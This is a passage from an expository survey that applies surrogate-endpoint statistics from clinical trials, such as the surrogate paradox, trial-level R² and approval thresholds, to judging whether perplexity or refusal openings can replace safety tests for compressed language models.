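That result fits a wider doubt that any surrogate captures the whole effect of a treatment. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, call this standard very high and probably unrealistic, and Manyara and colleagues consider the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. Prentice himself was "somewhat pessimistic", pointing to a large prevention trial that changed blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without producing the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

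A partial failure can still be useful if it shows what the proxy leaves out. Prentice suggested recording more detail, such as partial as well as complete shrinkage of a tumour. A developer could likewise check the middle of a reply as well as its opening, which would catch some models that apologise and then help. Each addition brings the proxy closer to judging the full reply, both in what it measures and in how much work it takes.

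### The surrogate paradox

A bypass can weaken a proxy or even make it misleading about whether a treatment helps or harms. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) introduced the term "surrogate paradox" for cases in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. CAST is the usual example.

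In the worked example, suppose a developer repairs the compressed model so that it opens with a refusal on 95% of prompts but gives harmful help after 12% of those openings. Its harm rate is 0.95 × 12% + 0.05 × 80% = 15.4%. The reference model opened with a refusal less often (90%) but also had a lower harm rate (9.8%).

With a yes/no proxy, this reversal can happen only if independence fails. When independence holds, the change in harm equals the change in the rate of refusal openings multiplied by a fixed difference in risk, so more refusals must mean less harm. A proxy with three or more values offers no such protection if a developer looks only at its average. Suppose a program scores each opening 0 for a flat refusal, 1 for a hedged one and 2 for agreement, and both models give harmful help after 2%, 5% and 80% of these openings respectively:

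| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Average score | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 60% | 30% | 1.2 | 27.2% |
| Compressed model | 40% | 10% | 50% | 1.1 | 41.3% |

All four criteria hold, and the average score has moved toward refusal, but harm has risen by 14.1 points. Many hedged refusals became flat refusals, which prevented little harm, but others became agreement, which caused a great deal. The developer has to compare the whole distribution of scores and weight each score by its risk.

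In 2013 Tyler VanderWeele identified three ways the paradox can arise, which MacCormick and colleagues present as questions to ask of any surrogate. Two of them appear in Fleming and DeMets's diagram: the treatment has a direct effect on the outcome that bypasses the surrogate, or the surrogate and the outcome share a common cause. In the third, the treatment changes the surrogate in some people, but the outcome depends on the surrogate in different people. A researcher can trust a surrogate more if all three are unlikely, though deciding whether they are is still a judgement about mechanism. For refusal openings, Kaya's experiment makes a direct effect hard to dismiss.

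### Following each prompt through both models

In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed an alternative called principal stratification. It groups patients by the surrogate values they would have under each treatment and compares outcomes within each group. The comparison is causal because the treatment a patient receives does not affect the patient's group. Weir and Taylor describe the main requirement, causal necessity, under which the treatment can affect the outcome only in patients whose surrogate it also affects. A good surrogate must also predict the outcome in later studies.

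In medicine, estimating the sizes of these groups requires strong assumptions, but a developer who has run every prompt through both models can count the prompts in each group. The table gives these counts for 1,000 prompts in the version of the worked example where harm rises to 24.0%. It assumes that compression removes some refusal openings but adds none, and that the average risks apply within each group.

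| Which model opens with a refusal | Prompts | Harmful replies, reference | Harmful replies, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 800 | 16 | 80 |
| Only the reference model | 100 | 2 | 80 |
| Neither | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 98 | 240 |

Causal necessity fails, since 64 of the 142 additional harmful replies came from prompts where both models opened with a refusal.

Chen and colleagues showed that even a proxy that meets this requirement can mislead. For example, a test might have 100 prompts, 20 of which ask for something the model doesn't know, so its replies to them are harmless however they open. On the other 80, the model gives harmful help whenever it doesn't open with a refusal. The reference model opens with a refusal on 8 of the 20 unanswerable prompts and 74 of the 80 dangerous ones, so it gives 6 harmful replies. Compression adds refusals on the other 12 unanswerable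 prompts and removes 6 from the dangerous ones. Refusal openings rise from 82 to 88, while harmful replies double from 6 to 12. Causal necessity still holds, because the outcome changes only on prompts where the opening changes. The higher overall refusal rate would look like an improvement, but comparing the models prompt by prompt would reveal the six lost refusals.

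## Testing a proxy across many experiments

The ratio between a treatment's effect on the true outcome and its effect on the surrogate may differ from one treatment to the next. The meta-analytic approach, which statisticians developed in the late 1990s, therefore uses many trials. Researchers estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the true outcome in each trial, then plot the pair as one point. If the points lie close to a line, they can predict a new treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate.

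For compression, each combination of model, compression method and setting counts as a trial, with the reference model as the control group. For example, a 4-bit GPTQ copy of a Llama model might have 3% higher perplexity than the reference model and a refusal rate 5 points lower. This approach uses only one proxy value per trial, so it can test perplexity and bits per weight, which cannot be tested with the Prentice criteria.

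### Two levels of association

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, describe the method in two stages. The first fits a pair of equations to the patients in each trial i:

S = μ_Si + α_i Z + ε_S

T = μ_Ti + β_i Z + ε_T

Z is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. α_i and β_i are the treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome, and the ε terms are each patient's deviations from the group average. The second stage measures how well α_i predicts β_i across trials.

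This gives two measures of association. The individual-level R² is the squared correlation between ε_S and ε_T. It is high if patients who do better than their group on the surrogate also do better than their group on the outcome. The trial-level R², in its simplest form, is the squared correlation between α_i and β_i, which is the share of variation in β_i that α_i accounts for.

Buyse and colleagues applied the method to four trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients, to test whether time to progression could stand in for survival time. In the two larger trials, the correlation between the two times was 0.944 after adjusting for treatment, an individual-level R² of 0.89. This mostly means that patients whose cancer progresses late also die late. Four trials were too few to estimate the trial-level R², so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate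 trial, which gave them 50 units of 2 to 274 patients each.

Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes had proposed a related model in 1997, which Weir and Taylor summarise. In words, it is:

effect on outcome = intercept + slope × effect on surrogate + scatter

A surrogate consistent with the Prentice criteria has an intercept of zero and a nonzero slope, and a perfect one also has no scatter. The intercept is especially important for compression because it is the predicted change in safety when the proxy does not change. If the intercept were a 6-point fall in the refusal rate, a developer who approved copies because their perplexity had not changed would lose an average of six refusals per hundred harmful requests. The developer could not detect this from the trial-level R², since adding a constant to every outcome does not change it.

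### Minimal residual disease in myeloma

Newly diagnosed patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, can now live for more than four years before the disease progresses, so trials that wait for progression are slow. The proposed surrogate is the share of patients who are in complete response and negative for minimal residual disease (MRD), the cancer cells that remain after treatment in numbers too small for routine tests to find. Patients count as MRD-negative if a more sensitive test finds no more than one cancer cell in 100,000.

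In a briefing for its advisers, the FDA (2024) estimated how well a treatment's effect on this share after 12 months predicted its effect on progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer progressing:

| Patients | Comparisons of two treatments | Trial-level R² (95% confidence interval) | Surrogate threshold effect (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly diagnosed, eligible for a transplant | 13 | 0.35 (below 0.01 to 0.77) | 4.95 |
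| Newly diagnosed, not eligible | 7 | 0.83 (0.61 to above 0.99) | 2.12 |
| Relapsed or resistant to treatment | 4 | 0.00 (below 0.01 to 0.10) | None |

The individual-level association was strong in all three groups. Among relapsed patients, those who became MRD-negative at any time had 8.7 times the odds of remaining free of progression, but the corresponding trial-level R² was only 0.11.

*Leveraging AI to Evaluate Minimal Residual Disease Endpoint Surrogacy in Multiple Myeloma* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 20 comparisons and found a trial-level R² of 0.71, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.89. For relapsed patients, seven comparisons gave 0.72. The FDA's earlier estimate of zero came from only four comparisons, which shows how unstable the measure is with so few trials. Ren and colleagues also found a strong individual-level association, with an odds ratio of 7.28, although they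 calculated it from synthetic patient records reconstructed from published survival curves. They explain that the two levels can differ because the same gain in MRD may not produce the same gain in survival when treatments work by different mechanisms.

In April 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 12 to 0 to support MRD as an endpoint for accelerated approval, a provisional licence that later results must confirm. One panel member, quoted in OncLive's *FDA's ODAC Supports MRD as an End Point for Approval*, said that MRD still fell short of true surrogacy. The earlier BELLINI trial, which the FDA's briefing cites, gives a reason for caution, because adding the drug venetoclax improved both MRD and progression-free survival but more patients died. The FDA followed the vote with draft guidance, *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026). According to *Iberdomide enters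 multiple myeloma care*, the agency has since approved the drug iberdomide on this basis, though its survival results are still to come.

### How strong an association is enough

Few agencies that assess new treatments specify how high the trial-level R² must be. Weir and Taylor report that only 29 of 73 agencies had guidance on surrogates, and only Germany's IQWiG discussed numerical cut-offs. IQWiG considers a surrogate highly reliable if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is at least 0.85, which corresponds to an R² of 0.72. It regards a correlation of 0.7 or less, an R² of 0.49, as too weak. The lower end of Ren and colleagues' pooled R² estimate, 0.52, falls between these thresholds. Britain's NICE sets no number but does not accept an individual-level association alone. Australia's PBAC asks for the intercept and slope as well as the R².

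Developers should look closely at the intercept, because a wide interval that includes zero is weak evidence that the intercept is zero. In an analysis of relapsed myeloma patients, measurable residual disease (MRD) met preset criteria for a valid surrogate, partly because the interval for the intercept included zero (−0.14, interval −0.39 to 0.11) (OncLive, 2026). If the analysis used the customary logarithmic scale, a treatment with no effect on MRD could still cut the rate of progression by as much as 32% or raise it by as much as 12%.

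The R² is also hard to use for decisions. Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, point out that no value below 1 marks a surrogate as good enough. They recommend also calculating the surrogate threshold effect, which Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse introduced in 2006. This is the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets a researcher predict, with stated confidence, that the treatment affects the outcome at all. One threshold in the FDA's figures is an odds ratio of 4.95, which means that if 20% of patients on the old treatment become MRD-negative, at least 55% must do so on the new one. With a threshold of 2.12, 35% is enough. Both thresholds assume a new trial large enough to detect any real effect on progression, so in practice they may be higher.

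A developer needs to work backwards from the largest acceptable loss of safety to the largest acceptable change in the proxy. Suppose that across past checkpoints the refusal rate fell by an average of 1 percentage point plus 2 points for each 1% rise in perplexity, with a standard deviation of 3 points around that line. To be 95% confident that a new copy has lost less than 10 points, the developer must leave a margin of 1.645 × 3 = 4.9 points. Perplexity can then rise by at most (10 − 1 − 4.9) / 2, or about 2%. If the developer would tolerate a loss of only 5 points, no copy passes, because the loss could be as large as 1 + 4.9 = 5.9 points even if perplexity didn't change.

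The R² for this proxy depends heavily on which checkpoints are included. If they include ruined 2-bit copies, so that the changes in refusal have a standard deviation of 20 points, the R² would be 1 − 3²/20² = 0.98. With only less damaged copies and a standard deviation of 4 points, it would be 1 − 3²/4² = 0.44. The proxy's typical error would be 3 points in both cases. A high R² from a study that ranges from eight bits down to two is therefore weak evidence that the proxy can distinguish between two 4-bit formats.

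### Why copies of one model add little

Buyse and colleagues got 50 units from four ovarian cancer trials by splitting them by hospital. Compression researchers can do something similar by making many copies of each model, as Kadadekar did. Splitting by hospital added some variety, because hospitals treat different patients. But every hospital compared the same two drug combinations, so the extra units gave no evidence of how well the surrogate would work for a third combination.

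Testing copies of one model at different bit widths has a similar limitation. With fewer bits, perplexity usually rises and safety eventually changes too, so plotting safety against perplexity tends to produce a curve even if perplexity has no direct connection with refusal. Another model may follow a different curve. To predict what will happen to a new model, a developer has to know how much the curves vary between models, and testing one model gives only one curve.

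Suppose a study of six models finds that the refusal rate falls by an average of 2 points for each 1% rise in perplexity, and that this slope varies between models with a standard deviation of 1. The 95% prediction interval for the slope of a seventh model is

2 ± 2.57 × 1 × √(1 + 1/6), or −0.8 to 4.8

where 2.57 is the value from the t distribution for six models. The developer could not rule out that the new model refuses more often as its perplexity rises. Testing 70 copies of each model instead of seven would measure the six slopes more precisely but would hardly narrow the interval. With 20 models, it would run from −0.1 to 4.1.

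Even separate models are not always independent. Those in one family often share training data and safety training, and several student models may have learned from the same teacher. Six models from four families may therefore provide little more evidence than four independent models. Variety is also valuable because, as Buyse and colleagues argue, a relationship deserves more confidence if it stays the same across different patients and treatments. The evidence on perplexity addresses whether even the direction of the relationship stays the same across model families.

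Clustering also affects how to check the predictions. Ren and colleagues left out one trial at a time and found that their R² stayed between 0.63 and 0.80. The equivalent for compression is to leave out a model together with all its copies, because leaving out a single checkpoint while six copies of the same model remain in the data would make the proxy look better than it is.

### From clinical trials to language-model products

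Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies the trial-level approach to language models. He considers a company that changes a product, such as a customer-support agent, by rewriting its prompt or swapping the model. An offline evaluation scores each change cheaply. An A/B test gives the new version to a random share of users and measures its effect on an outcome, such as how many problems the agent resolves. Schultzberg wants a rule for deciding, based on the evaluation, whether to ship a change, drop it or send it to an A/B test. For compression, the equivalent choices are to approve a checkpoint, reject it or run the full safety tests.

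Schultzberg first proves that a proxy can have unit-level surrogacy without trial-level surrogacy, and the reverse. Refusal openings, for example, can have strong unit-level surrogacy but weak trial-level surrogacy. In one model, losing the opening refusal might raise the risk of harmful help by 78 percentage points. In another, which mostly gives evasive replies when it does not refuse, the increase might be only 5 points. If compression removes the opening refusal from 10% of prompts, harm rises by 7.8 points in the first model and 0.5 in the second. The change in openings explains the entire effect in each model, but the size of that change does not predict how much harm rises. Schultzberg's proof uses a more extreme case, in which the link between evaluation and outcome switches sign at random from one experiment to the next, so the effect on the evaluation gives no information about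 whether the outcome improved.

In his opposite case, the evaluation and the outcome are two noisy readings of the same underlying shift. Every change has the same average effect on both, so the average effect on one perfectly predicts the average effect on the other. But a single noisy reading does not fully capture the shift, so the treatment still helps predict the outcome after adjusting for the evaluation, and the independence criterion fails. A proxy that fails this criterion can therefore still be useful across many changes. In Kaya's experiment, quantization affected harm in Qwen2.5-3B in a way that checking the opening would miss. Refusal openings could still work as a proxy across models if that additional harm rose in step with the loss of openings.

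### How noise weakens the observed relationship

A company can only estimate the true effects from a limited number of test questions and users. The noise in these estimates makes the relationship look weaker than it is. The observed R² equals the true R² multiplied by the reliability of each measurement, which is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between changes.

In Schultzberg's running example, the evaluation effects have a true variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, so their reliability is 4/5 = 0.8. The outcome effects have a true variance of 0.09 and equal noise, which gives 0.5. With a true R² of 0.6, the company would observe

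0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and might wrongly abandon a useful evaluation. The remedy is to subtract the known noise variances before calculating the R². In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and equal amounts of noise and real variation, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average, and the corrected one was too high by 0.03.

The same arithmetic applies to refusal rates. Suppose the true changes across checkpoints have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and compression changes the answer to one prompt in ten. A test with 100 prompts has a noise variance of about 10, so its reliability is 25/35, or 0.71. With 1,000 prompts, the reliability rises to 25/26, or 0.96. Developers can mostly solve this problem by using more prompts, which is much easier than recruiting more patients.

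However, the correction assumes that the errors in the proxy and the outcome are unrelated. A developer would break this assumption by scoring a short refusal test on the same replies as the full safety test. In a simulation where the true R² was 0.60, Schultzberg's method estimated 0.86 when the two errors had a correlation of 0.3, and 0.98 when the correlation was 0.5. Copies of one model also share a source of error, because the developer compares all of them with the same replies from the reference model. If the refusal rate in those replies happens to be 2 points too high, every copy appears to have lost 2 points more than it did.

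### A threshold for approval

Schultzberg's rule ships a change only if the chance that it fails to improve the outcome is below a chosen limit. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, the evaluation score must rise by at least

μ_S + (z√v − μ_Y) × A / C

He calls this the surrogate threshold effect. The averages of past effects on the evaluation and the outcome are μ_S and μ_Y. A is the variance of the observed evaluation effects, C is the covariance between the true effects, and v is the variance in the outcome that remains once the evaluation result is known. The limit on risk determines z, which is 1.28 for a limit of 10%. In the running example, the threshold is

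0.5 + (1.28 × 0.216 − 0.05) × 5 / 0.465 = 2.94 points

A similar calculation puts the threshold for killing a change at a fall of 3.02 points. Everything between the two goes to an A/B test. The share of changes that the rule can decide depends heavily on the true R²:

| True R² | Rise needed to ship | Shipped | Killed | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
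| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

An R² of 0.6, which many researchers would consider respectable, saves only about one test in five. Halving the noise in the evaluation also helps, lowering the threshold from 2.94 points to 2.36. These shares would not carry over directly to compression, because the rule treats any change that does not improve the outcome as a mistake. Compression seldom aims to improve safety, so a developer would have to define a mistake as a loss larger than they can accept.

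### When the judge is less accurate on one version

A judge model that is equally accurate on both versions shrinks every effect by the same factor and leaves the R² unchanged. Schultzberg's example has a judge that recognises 90% of good replies and 95% of bad ones, which gives a factor of 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. Suppose a change raises the share of good replies by 2 points, to 65%, but the judge recognises only 87% of the good replies from the new version. The measured effect is then

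0.85 × 2 − 0.03 × 65 = −0.25 points

The 3-point loss in the judge's accuracy made an improvement look like a decline. Using more test questions would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias. If the company knew only that the judge's accuracy might differ by up to 3 points between versions, the true effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points. With human labels on replies from both versions, the company could estimate the bias and remove it.

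The judge scores the proxy in Schultzberg's example, but in compression it usually scores the safety outcome, and sometimes both. If a judge misses harmful replies written in the slightly garbled style of a 3-bit copy, it will underestimate the harm for every 3-bit copy, and perplexity will look like a worse proxy than it is. If the same judge scores both a short refusal test and the full safety test, its mistakes will move both results in the same direction and make the short test look like a better proxy than it is. Developers should therefore check the judge on replies from compressed models as well as from the reference model.

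### Pooling can create a false relationship

Schultzberg warns against pooling different kinds of change. His example has two equally common classes of change. Within each class, the evaluation effect and the outcome effect are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. Both effects average −3 in one class and +3 in the other. Pooling the classes adds 9 to each variance and to the covariance, so the R² is 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81. This R² comes entirely from the difference between the classes, so the evaluation is useless for choosing between two changes in the same class.

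A mixture of 8-bit and 2-bit copies could easily produce this pattern. The 8-bit copies would have almost unchanged perplexity and refusal rates, while the 2-bit copies would be much worse on both. Perplexity would then separate the two groups very well without identifying which 4-bit copies had lost their refusals. The FDA's myeloma analysis has a similar weakness. When the agency pooled all three groups of patients, the trial-level R² was between 0.51 and 0.61, although it was close to zero among relapsed patients alone. The agency noted that pooling the groups relies on the assumption that MRD works similarly in each of them.

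Pooling classes can also make the rule unsafe when some relationship exists. In a simulation, Schultzberg combined a class with an R² of 0.72 and one with an R² of 0.02, then set a threshold meant to limit wrong approvals to 5%. In the weaker class, 10.6% of approvals were wrong. A threshold calculated for that class alone would have been 13.5 points, and every change in the class would have gone to an A/B test.

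### A test on real headlines

Schultzberg also applied the rule to data from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of experiments on its headlines. He used 183 headline changes, each from a different experiment. A small OpenAI model rated each headline from 0 to 100 on how clearly readers could tell from it what they would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, so noise could not explain the weak relationship between them (corrected R² = 0.023). The rule required a rise of 134 points, but the largest possible rise is 100, so it approved none of the 183 changes and sent them all to an A/B test.

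The rule behaved as a cautious rule should when a proxy has little value. But this was an easy case, because clear headlines don't necessarily attract clicks, and the rule avoided wrong approvals by approving nothing. Schultzberg has not yet shown on real data that the rule makes good decisions when the proxy does predict the outcome.

### Which assumptions are doubtful for compression

The independence result, the effect of noise, the judge's bias and the false relationship from pooling all follow from general algebra, so they also apply to compressed models. But the approval threshold depends on stronger assumptions.

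One requirement is exchangeability, meaning that past changes and the next one are independent draws from the same population. Copies of one model are not independent, and a new quantization method may not belong to the same population as the old ones. Exchangeability is most plausible within a narrow compression class, such as 4-bit copies made by one method from similar models, but few independent models will be available in such a class. Schultzberg simulated the rule with a 5% limit on wrong approvals. Even when he estimated the rule from 100 independent changes, the true rate exceeded the limit in 20% of runs and reached 16.8% in the worst one.

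The choice of past checkpoints can also distort the estimate. Developers often run safety tests only on copies that have already passed a quality check. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a similar filter makes his correction give an R² of 1 when the true value is 0.6, because the correction subtracts more noise than the remaining data contain. A developer who knows the filter's exact rule can adjust for it, but someone who collects popular compressed models from the internet probably can't.

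Departures from the normal distribution are a further concern. In the simulations, heavy tails and moderate skew did little damage, but a hidden mixture did much more. When one change in five came from a group with a weaker link between evaluation and outcome, the estimated R² was nearly correct (0.34, against a true value of 0.33), yet 26.2% of approvals were wrong under a rule meant to allow 10%. Compression may well produce such mixtures. Most of a developer's 4-bit copies might lose both quality and refusals, while a few lose only refusals, as Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of a small Llama model did. Schultzberg notes that his checks on past data can miss such a group, which is one reason he recommends random audits after deployment.

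## Perplexity, accuracy and text quality as proxies

The most common quality score for compressed models is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts an existing text. The model reads the text token by token and, before seeing each token, gives it a probability. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum over i of log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens))

where N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ | earlier tokens) is the probability the model gave to token i. This equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities, which Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, use to find the answer a model favours. If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model did as badly as if it had chosen among four equally likely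 tokens each time.

### Why developers compare compression methods by perplexity

Perplexity takes little compute to measure because the model doesn't have to write replies for a judge to score. Rath and Maliakkal (2026) computed it from 256 samples of 512 tokens each in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*. Perplexity is also closely related to the quantity that a model's initial training minimizes, as Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Perplexity*. Recent papers still use it to compare methods. For example, *Boosting Entropy with Bell Box Quantization* compares a new method with competing ones by perplexity at one to four bits.

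*LLMCBench* (2024) noted that comparisons of compression methods left out trustworthiness. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger write in *UNICOMP* that much of the literature still relies on perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. They suggest that researchers have in effect optimized their methods for such tests, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The same pressure could make perplexity a worse proxy for safety, because a method that limits error on ordinary text may leave more of the error in weights that matter mainly for refusing.

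Averaging also hides changes in refusal. Wikipedia articles rarely contain anything like a refusal, but suppose one token in 1,000 of the test text were the first word of one, and compression cut the probability of each such token from 0.9 to 0.1. The average log probability would fall by ln(9)/1,000, or 0.0022, so perplexity would rise by only 0.2%, even though the model would seldom begin those refusals.

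### The argument for relying on quality

A developer who skips safety tests because quality scores are steady expects refusals to survive compression for as long as quality does. This assumes that compression damages a model's abilities together, that refusal is no more fragile than the others, and that both things are true of the next model as well as the last one. The first assumption has some support because rounding disturbs every weight, so it should damage every ability. The second has some because refusing an obviously harmful request seems easier than solving a maths problem.

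Early audits gave the argument some support. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) used aggregate scores to evaluate the trustworthiness of compressed models. *Beyond Perplexity* looked at separate harms in 140 compressed copies of four models with 7 or 13 billion weights. Quantization to 8 or 4 bits mostly preserved perplexity, bias and toxicity, so steady perplexity would have correctly indicated that average bias and toxicity were steady too. Perplexity was less reliable for individual groups. An AWQ copy of Llama-2-13B became 10.6 points more biased about age and 1.5 points less biased about combinations of race and gender.

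Pruning the smallest weights of Llama-2-13B until it wrote gibberish lowered its toxicity score almost to zero, because the classifier detected nothing offensive in the output. A safety score can therefore improve because text quality has collapsed. None of these tests measured refusal, which later studies found to be less stable.

### Perplexity and refusal in the cache study

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou compared perplexity with refusal in 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the key-value cache. They measured perplexity on WikiText. To measure refusal, they had each model answer the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard benchmark. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling could not change the replies. The WildGuard classifier labelled each reply as a refusal or not, and it agreed with human labels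 on 94% of a sample of 200 replies.

| Model and cache precision | Perplexity, relative to 16 bits | Refusal flip rate | Refusal rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 1.03 times | 15.2% | 63.1%, 61.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | 1.26 times | 20.1% | 91.9%, 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 3 bits | 1.52 times | 0.8% | 99.0%, 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 4.8 times | 1.7% | 93.1%, 96.3% |
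| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | 4.9 times | 43.7% | 96.9%, 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 bits | 6,900 times | 90.3% | 99.0%, 10.0% |

The authors emphasize that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity barely changed. But its overall refusal rate fell by only 1.2 points. Of the 328 requests it had refused, it now answered about 50, and it refused about 44 others that it had previously answered. Many of these were probably borderline, since even the 8-bit cache flipped 2.7% of refusals. The flips still matter to anyone worried about those requests, but they are weak evidence that the model became more willing to help with harmful requests in general.

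Yi-1.5-9B is a clearer failure, because its refusal rate fell by 17 points while perplexity rose by 26%. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini are even stronger evidence against a common threshold, because their perplexity rose by almost the same factor, yet Llama kept nearly all its refusals and Phi lost more than 40% of its refusals.

### How closely the two rankings agree

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tabulate both perplexity and AdvBench flip rates for all 11 models at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits, which gives 44 combinations. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if a larger rise in perplexity always goes with a higher flip rate, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Calculated from those tables, it depends heavily on which combinations are included:

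| Combinations included | Number | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44 | 0.84 |
| Perplexity below 5 times the 16-bit value | 30 | 0.55 |
| Perplexity below 1.2 times the 16-bit value | 22 | 0.46 |
| 4-bit caches only, without Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 0.27 |

The correlation of 0.84 is largely due to 14 combinations in which perplexity rose at least ninefold and flip rates were 50% or more. In the other 30, perplexity stayed below five times the 16-bit value and flip rates were lower. Pooling the two groups produces a high correlation, as Schultzberg warned, although perplexity and flip rate are still somewhat related among the less damaged models.

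The last row is the most relevant to a developer deciding whether to use a 4-bit cache. It excludes Qwen2.5-7B because that model's perplexity had already risen drastically. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.8, so perplexity might be moderately useful for this decision or no use at all.

If the developer approved every combination with perplexity below 1.2 times the 16-bit value, 22 combinations would pass, including 4-bit caches for Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Yi-1.5-9B, which had flip rates of 15.2%, 10.6% and 5.4%. The rule would also reject 3-bit caches for four models that lost no more than 2.4% of their refusals.

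### Text quality and hidden-danger checkpoints

Kadadekar tested quantized weights and used scores for written replies instead of perplexity. The study covers 51 checkpoints: six baselines (one per model), 34 compressed GGUF copies, five AWQ copies and six GPTQ copies. Each baseline is the model's 16-bit version or, where that was unavailable, its most precise copy.

The quality battery had 735 prompts per checkpoint, on tasks such as summarizing, answering questions and writing code. BERTScore measured how close a reply was in meaning to a reference answer, ROUGE-L measured the longest sequence of words the two shared, and a third score measured coherence. The safety battery had 468 prompts testing refusal, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias.

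Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, calculating each correlation separately within each model. In every pair, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. For BERTScore and refusal, it was positive for three models and negative for three. A developer who found that higher quality meant more refusals in one model could therefore be wrong to expect the same in another.

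However, each correlation is calculated from only about eight copies. If the true correlation were 0.3 in all six models, about a quarter of samples that small would give a negative value, and the six correlations would differ in sign about 80% of the time. The result is good evidence against a strong, consistent relationship but not against a weak one. Kadadekar also treats it as a rough screen and relies more on individual failures.

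He calls a checkpoint "hidden-danger" if its quality falls by no more than 2 points, or improves, while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. A "near-hidden-danger" checkpoint may lose up to 5 points of quality. There were nine of the former and one of the latter:

| Model | Compression | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
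| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B (near-hidden-danger) | GGUF Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies were hidden-danger checkpoints. Two more, both made from Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost both quality and safety. A quality check would have caught those two but missed the seven hidden-danger checkpoints.

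### How solid the hidden-danger results are

The main judge was a Gemma model with 12 billion weights. The second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with it on 89.9% of the replies that both labelled. Agreement ranged from 98.0% on bias questions to 73.8% on truthfulness. Sonnet was stricter about harmful answers that came with disclaimers. Kadadekar reports that none of the ten checkpoints changed category. But both judges are language models, and they could share errors that a human would not make.

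The refusal losses in the table also seem to come from a program that searches for refusal phrases rather than from a judge. By the Gemma judge's labels, no Q3_K_S copy's refusal rate changed by more than 8.2 points, so the Q3_K_S copy in the table would fall below the 10-point threshold. For one Mistral-7B copy, the two methods gave refusal rates 65 points apart. The largest failures appear with both methods, since the judge's labels also show changes of up to 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ.

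Software is a more serious concern, because Kadadekar ran the GGUF copies in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ copies in two others. Rounding seldom improves a model, so a rise of more than 8 points in the quality of Llama-3.2-1B suggests that something else may have changed too. The chat format, meaning the markers that separate the user's request from the model's reply, may have differed. Hua and colleagues cite evidence that departing from the format used in safety training can make a model write unsafe text, so a difference in format could have changed both quality and refusal. Running the uncompressed models in the same programs, with identical formatting, would show whether the software or format caused the changes.

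This problem is less likely to affect the GGUF copies, and their failures are much smaller. The Qwen2.5-7B copy lost 12.27 points, or 27 refusals if the test had 220 harmful requests, as the figures in the table imply. Hidden-danger checkpoints therefore probably exist, but the study is weaker evidence that AWQ and GPTQ generally produce them. The study also tested no models larger than about 7 billion weights.

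### Benchmark accuracy

Von Rad and colleagues compared retained performance with six kinds of reliability in 17 compressed models. They made these from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by pruning, quantization and distillation. Performance included knowledge, reasoning, multilingual tasks and following instructions. Its rank correlations with reliability were:

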